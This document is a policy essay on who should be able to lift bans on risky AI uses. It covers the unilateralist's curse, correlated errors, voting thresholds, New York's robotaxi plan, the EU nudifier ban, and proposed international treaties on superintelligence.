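So far we have assumed that every state knows the true values of b and h. But governments have to estimate them, and some will be too optimistic. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study groups whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can act alone, so the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

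If each of N governments has an independent chance p of wrongly permitting a use, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 5%, that chance is about 75% with 27 governments, as in the EU, and about 92% with 50, as in the United States.

The unilateralist's curse matters only where one state's permission exposes everyone to the harm. If 27 states each decide whether to allow street cameras and the harm stays local, one or two will probably get it wrong and their own residents will suffer. But one mistake may be as bad as 27 if it allows the release of something dangerous to the whole world.

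A default prohibition helps by making permission harder to give. If a demanding procedure reduced each government's chance of wrongly permitting a use from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of 27 governments would do so would fall from 75% to 24%. But governments can reconsider, and if each had a 1% chance of making this error every year, the chance of at least one wrong permission within ten years would be about 93%.

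Governments could also correct for the unilateralist's curse themselves. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of four agents should act only if it estimates the action's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in all agents. The objection is fair, but a parliament under pressure from an industry is unlikely to discount its own optimism in this way.

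Another objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. In one of the failures, Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, and rabbits later became the country's most hated pest. The objection is strongest for ideas and leaks that powerful people want to suppress, and much weaker for something that nobody can take back once it starts to spread.

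### Shared mistakes

The 75% figure assumes that governments make their mistakes independently, but EU governments read many of the same studies and meet the same lobbyists. If their judgements were perfectly correlated, the chance that any of them got it wrong would be only 5%, but if one did, all 27 would.

In a more realistic case between these two, all 27 governments rely on the same expert report. Nine times out of ten the report is sound, and each government has a 2% chance of wrongly permitting the use. One time in ten it is misleading, and the chance rises to 32%. Each government still has a 5% chance of error overall, but the chance that at least one gets it wrong falls from 75% to about 48%. When the report is misleading, about nine governments wrongly permit the use at once. Correlation makes a lone mistake less likely, but it also makes agreement among many governments weaker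 evidence that they are right.

This problem may be severe for governments that take advice from AI systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The study concludes that asking all three is only slightly more informative than asking one. GPT-4o is old, and newer models may differ, but 27 ministries that consulted the same few models would have far fewer than 27 independent opinions.

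### Why giving everyone a veto doesn't work

A central authority could require every subunit to agree before any of them lifts the ban, so that no subunit can lift it by mistake on its own. But then a single mistaken refusal can block a good use. If each of 27 governments has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing a good use, there is a 75% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give the vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

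They find that a majority vote does much better, because the most extreme member no longer decides. If 27 governments each make independent mistakes 5% of the time, there is almost no chance that at least 14 get the same question wrong. In the example with the shared report, a majority wrongly permits the use about once in 400 decisions.

A simple majority isn't always the right threshold. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) starts from a model that weighs the harm of accepting a bad proposal separately from the harm of rejecting a good one. Governments can use the same distinction. If wrongly allowing a use could kill millions and wrongly refusing it would delay a useful product by a year, it makes sense to require a majority of two-thirds or more. If the harm from a use stays in one city, other cities don't need a vote on it.

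### Seven uses compared

The table sorts seven AI uses by how far the harm spreads, whether a government can reverse that harm and whether it can keep the use in one place. The last column is a judgement based on the other three.

| Use | Who bears the harm | Can a government reverse it? | Can it confine the use? | Who should be able to make exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Mostly people near the cameras | Largely, if police delete the data | Yes, if the cameras are fixed | Subunits, under central conditions |
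| Driverless taxis | People on the roads and drivers who lose work | It can stop the service, but can't undo a fatal crash | Yes, companies can limit where the cars drive | Subunits |
| AI therapy | Mostly the user and people close to them | Often, but not after a suicide | Partly | Subunits, if the rule depends on where the user is |
| Sexual deepfake tools | The person depicted, wherever they live | Rarely, because copies circulate | No | No subunit |
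| AI-run cyberattacks | Victims anywhere | Sometimes, but not once data has leaked | No | The owner of the target system, for tests |
| Help with biological weapons | Potentially everyone | No | No | A central body, for approved laboratories |
| Releasing the weights of the most capable models | Victims of misuse anywhere | No | No | Subunits jointly |

Live facial recognition in a town square is fairly well suited to local choice, because most of the people on camera are local voters. That share varies by site, however. Many passengers at Prague airport are foreigners who can't vote in Czech elections, so centrally set conditions matter more there.

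Bad advice from AI therapy mostly harms the user. A state that permits AI therapy therefore mainly puts its own residents at risk, provided that companies follow the rules of the state where the user is. But people in a state with a ban, such as Illinois, can still turn to general chatbots.

### New York's plan for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are one of the best candidates for local choice. They operate on particular streets, and a government can order them off the road. California did this in October 2023, when it suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. But a company may send the same faulty software update to its cars in every city on the same day, so a central safety standard is useful even where cities decide whether to allow the cars.

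In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed something close to a local opt-in. Her plan would have let companies run driverless cars in cities with fewer than one million people, which excluded only New York City, according to WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026). A company would have needed approval from the state's transportation commissioner, a $1 million fee and proof of at least $5 million in financial security. The state would have backed pilots only in areas with clear local support. That is weaker than requiring a formal local vote, because if a city's mayor favored a pilot and its council opposed it, the company and its opponents could dispute whether local support was clear.

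Hochul withdrew the plan on 19 February (Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion*, 2026). Taxi drivers, labour groups and some legislators had opposed it, according to Newsday, and her spokesman said it didn't have enough support. *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (Streetsblog Empire State, 2026) reports that the timing puzzled some observers because neither chamber of the legislature had yet published its response to the budget. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, said it was disappointed and would keep working with legislators (Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*).

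Waymo's pilot of eight cars in New York City expired soon afterwards, on 31 March, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani did not seem eager to revive it, according to Zipper (2026) in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*.

State politics therefore kept cities such as Buffalo and Rochester from making a decision that would have mainly affected their own residents. Drivers in New York City may still have had a reason to object, since a successful service in Buffalo would have made it harder to keep the cars out of Manhattan. But New York City could have decided later, for itself, whether to allow them.

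### Europe's ban on "nudifier" apps

The EU chose a uniform ban for AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The issue became urgent after users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)). The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban. Member states and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)).

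Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The package also postponed other duties, so the vote doesn't measure support for the ban on nudification apps alone. Member states gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

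The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It separately bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the rules if it supplies a system for either purpose. It also breaks them if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, and it has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this. A user breaks them only by using a system to make such material.

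No member state can opt out of the ban on adult images or license an exception to it. The regulation allows doctors to use such images in diagnosis and treatment when a patient can't consent, for example in an emergency, but that exception is the same across the EU.

The ban on child sexual abuse material does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, which covers police investigations and tests of whether an AI system complies with the ban. A state's criminal law can therefore affect who may lawfully generate this material for such purposes, but states have much less choice here than they do over live facial recognition.

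The containment test supports a uniform ban on nonconsensual images, because the victim may live in another country and deleting the original image doesn't remove the copies. Oates's argument for local choice depends on places wanting different things, and states have little to disagree about here. The ban doesn't cover consensual images, and hardly anybody would argue that nonconsensual ones have a benefit.

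The main dispute was over the ban's scope. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a digital-rights group, warned in April that the ban could go too far, especially for open-source AI, and asked for it to cover only systems without adequate safeguards. The final text largely limits the ban in this way. If someone downloads a model and removes its safeguards, the ban can do little except punish that person for using the model.

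Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). But much of the enforcement is national. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it (The Brussels Times). A state that can't lawfully permit these apps could still tolerate them by not enforcing the ban. The same regulation limits this problem by giving the Commission's AI Office sole power to supervise companies whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models. Enforcement against a provider such as Grok's therefore doesn't depend on the Belgian authorities, though enforcement against a small app built on somebody else's model generally does.

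### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and model weights

An AI agent in one country can break into a hospital's computers in another, so s may be close to zero for a country that allows such attacks. Companies legitimately hire experts to attack their own systems and find the weak points, but this exception depends on the target owner's consent, regardless of which state the tester works in.

Access to a model with strong hacking abilities can also depend on the user. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare two ways of releasing one. A public release gives the model to defenders and attackers at the same time, while an early release to defenders alone leaves attackers one generation behind. In this analysis, the better choice depends more on the new model's improvement over the previous one than on its absolute capability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview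 to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A state could not have limited access to defenders by permitting the model only within its own borders, because attackers live there too.

The imbalance is far greater for biological weapons. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's population permits an AI service that gives detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and any harm would fall evenly across the world. If the country's share of the harm, s, is 0.01 and its benefit is 4, it would keep permitting the service until the expected harm exceeded 400, a hundred times the benefit. Vaccine researchers may need some of the same help, but a central body can license their laboratories without letting any country open the service to everyone. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans the weapons themselves and gives no member a right to opt in.

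A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Once a company has published them, it can't get the copies back. The benefits spread across borders too, because researchers and small firms everywhere can use the model for free. If a country receives 1% of the total benefit and suffers 1% of the total harm, it gains from a release exactly when all countries together would gain, so it has the right incentives when deciding whether to permit one. But the unilateralist's curse remains, because if 27 governments can each authorise a release, the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

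This argument applies only to models that could do serious harm if misused. For a weaker model, h is small and a default prohibition may not be needed. Companies in several countries already publish weights, so a new ban would have to start with models whose weights aren't yet public.

### Bans that countries can lift only together

National laws can't solve the unilateralist's curse for a technology that threatens other countries. Bostrom and colleagues note that even if everyone obeys national law, the same problem arises between nations, because the nation with the most favourable view of the technology is the most likely to permit it. Some people who fear the most advanced AI therefore want a global ban that no country can lift alone.

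The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The ban would stay until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. This is a default prohibition with a collective exception, but the one-sentence statement doesn't specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

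Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of the estimated amount OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in monitored facilities. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of top speed would need about five years to reach the training limit. People could keep using existing AI, and no member could raise the limit for itself.

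*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, instead proposes that one international institution develop advanced AI on behalf of its members and that everyone else be forbidden to develop it. This would remove the race between countries, but a failure or abuse of power at that institution could affect the whole world.

### Could anyone enforce it?

Large training runs need a lot of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors would be more likely to find a big data centre than a small biology laboratory. But a country could refuse to join an agreement, hide chips or leave later. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

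A fixed limit also gets weaker as methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after four years a training run at the limit would achieve what had previously needed 64 times as much computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. That ban would be harder to enforce, because people can develop new ideas without a data centre. They accept that AI progress could make their plan less effective, and that governments did not yet have the political will for it.

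### What would people lose by waiting?

Superintelligence might cure diseases that kill millions of people a year, and a ban would delay the cures. Suppose superintelligence would save 20 million lives a year, about a third of annual deaths, but carries some risk of killing all 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces that risk by more than 0.25 percentage points.

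Waiting looks worthwhile in this calculation only if the delay reduces the risk. Supporters expect researchers to use the time to learn how to control such systems. If they learned little, or if careful developers stopped while reckless ones carried on in secret, people would die because of the delay and no one would be safer. People who think the risk is tiny also have no reason to accept the delay, since it could remove hardly any risk.

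### Who would decide to lift the ban?

"Broad scientific consensus" is too vague to apply without a list of scientists and a voting rule. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that would profit from building it, while some of the best-known critics have publicly committed to a ban. Public support is also hard to define, because a majority of the world's people could favour lifting the ban while most Europeans opposed it.

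Countries would have the same difficulty. Bostrom and colleagues consider limiting the vote to those able to carry out the project, which here would give most of the power to the United States and China. They also consider including everyone affected, which would give most of the votes to countries that could not build superintelligence. A treaty could require a majority in both groups. That would protect the rest of the world from a decision by two governments, but it would also let either group keep the ban in place after the danger had passed.

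The losing side would also have to accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a project to cool the climate, where one nation intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. They suggest that the other four might reasonably exclude that nation from the vote. But excluding a country doesn't stop it from acting. A government that believed it was close to superintelligence would have far more to gain from leaving a treaty than Japan had from leaving the whaling convention.
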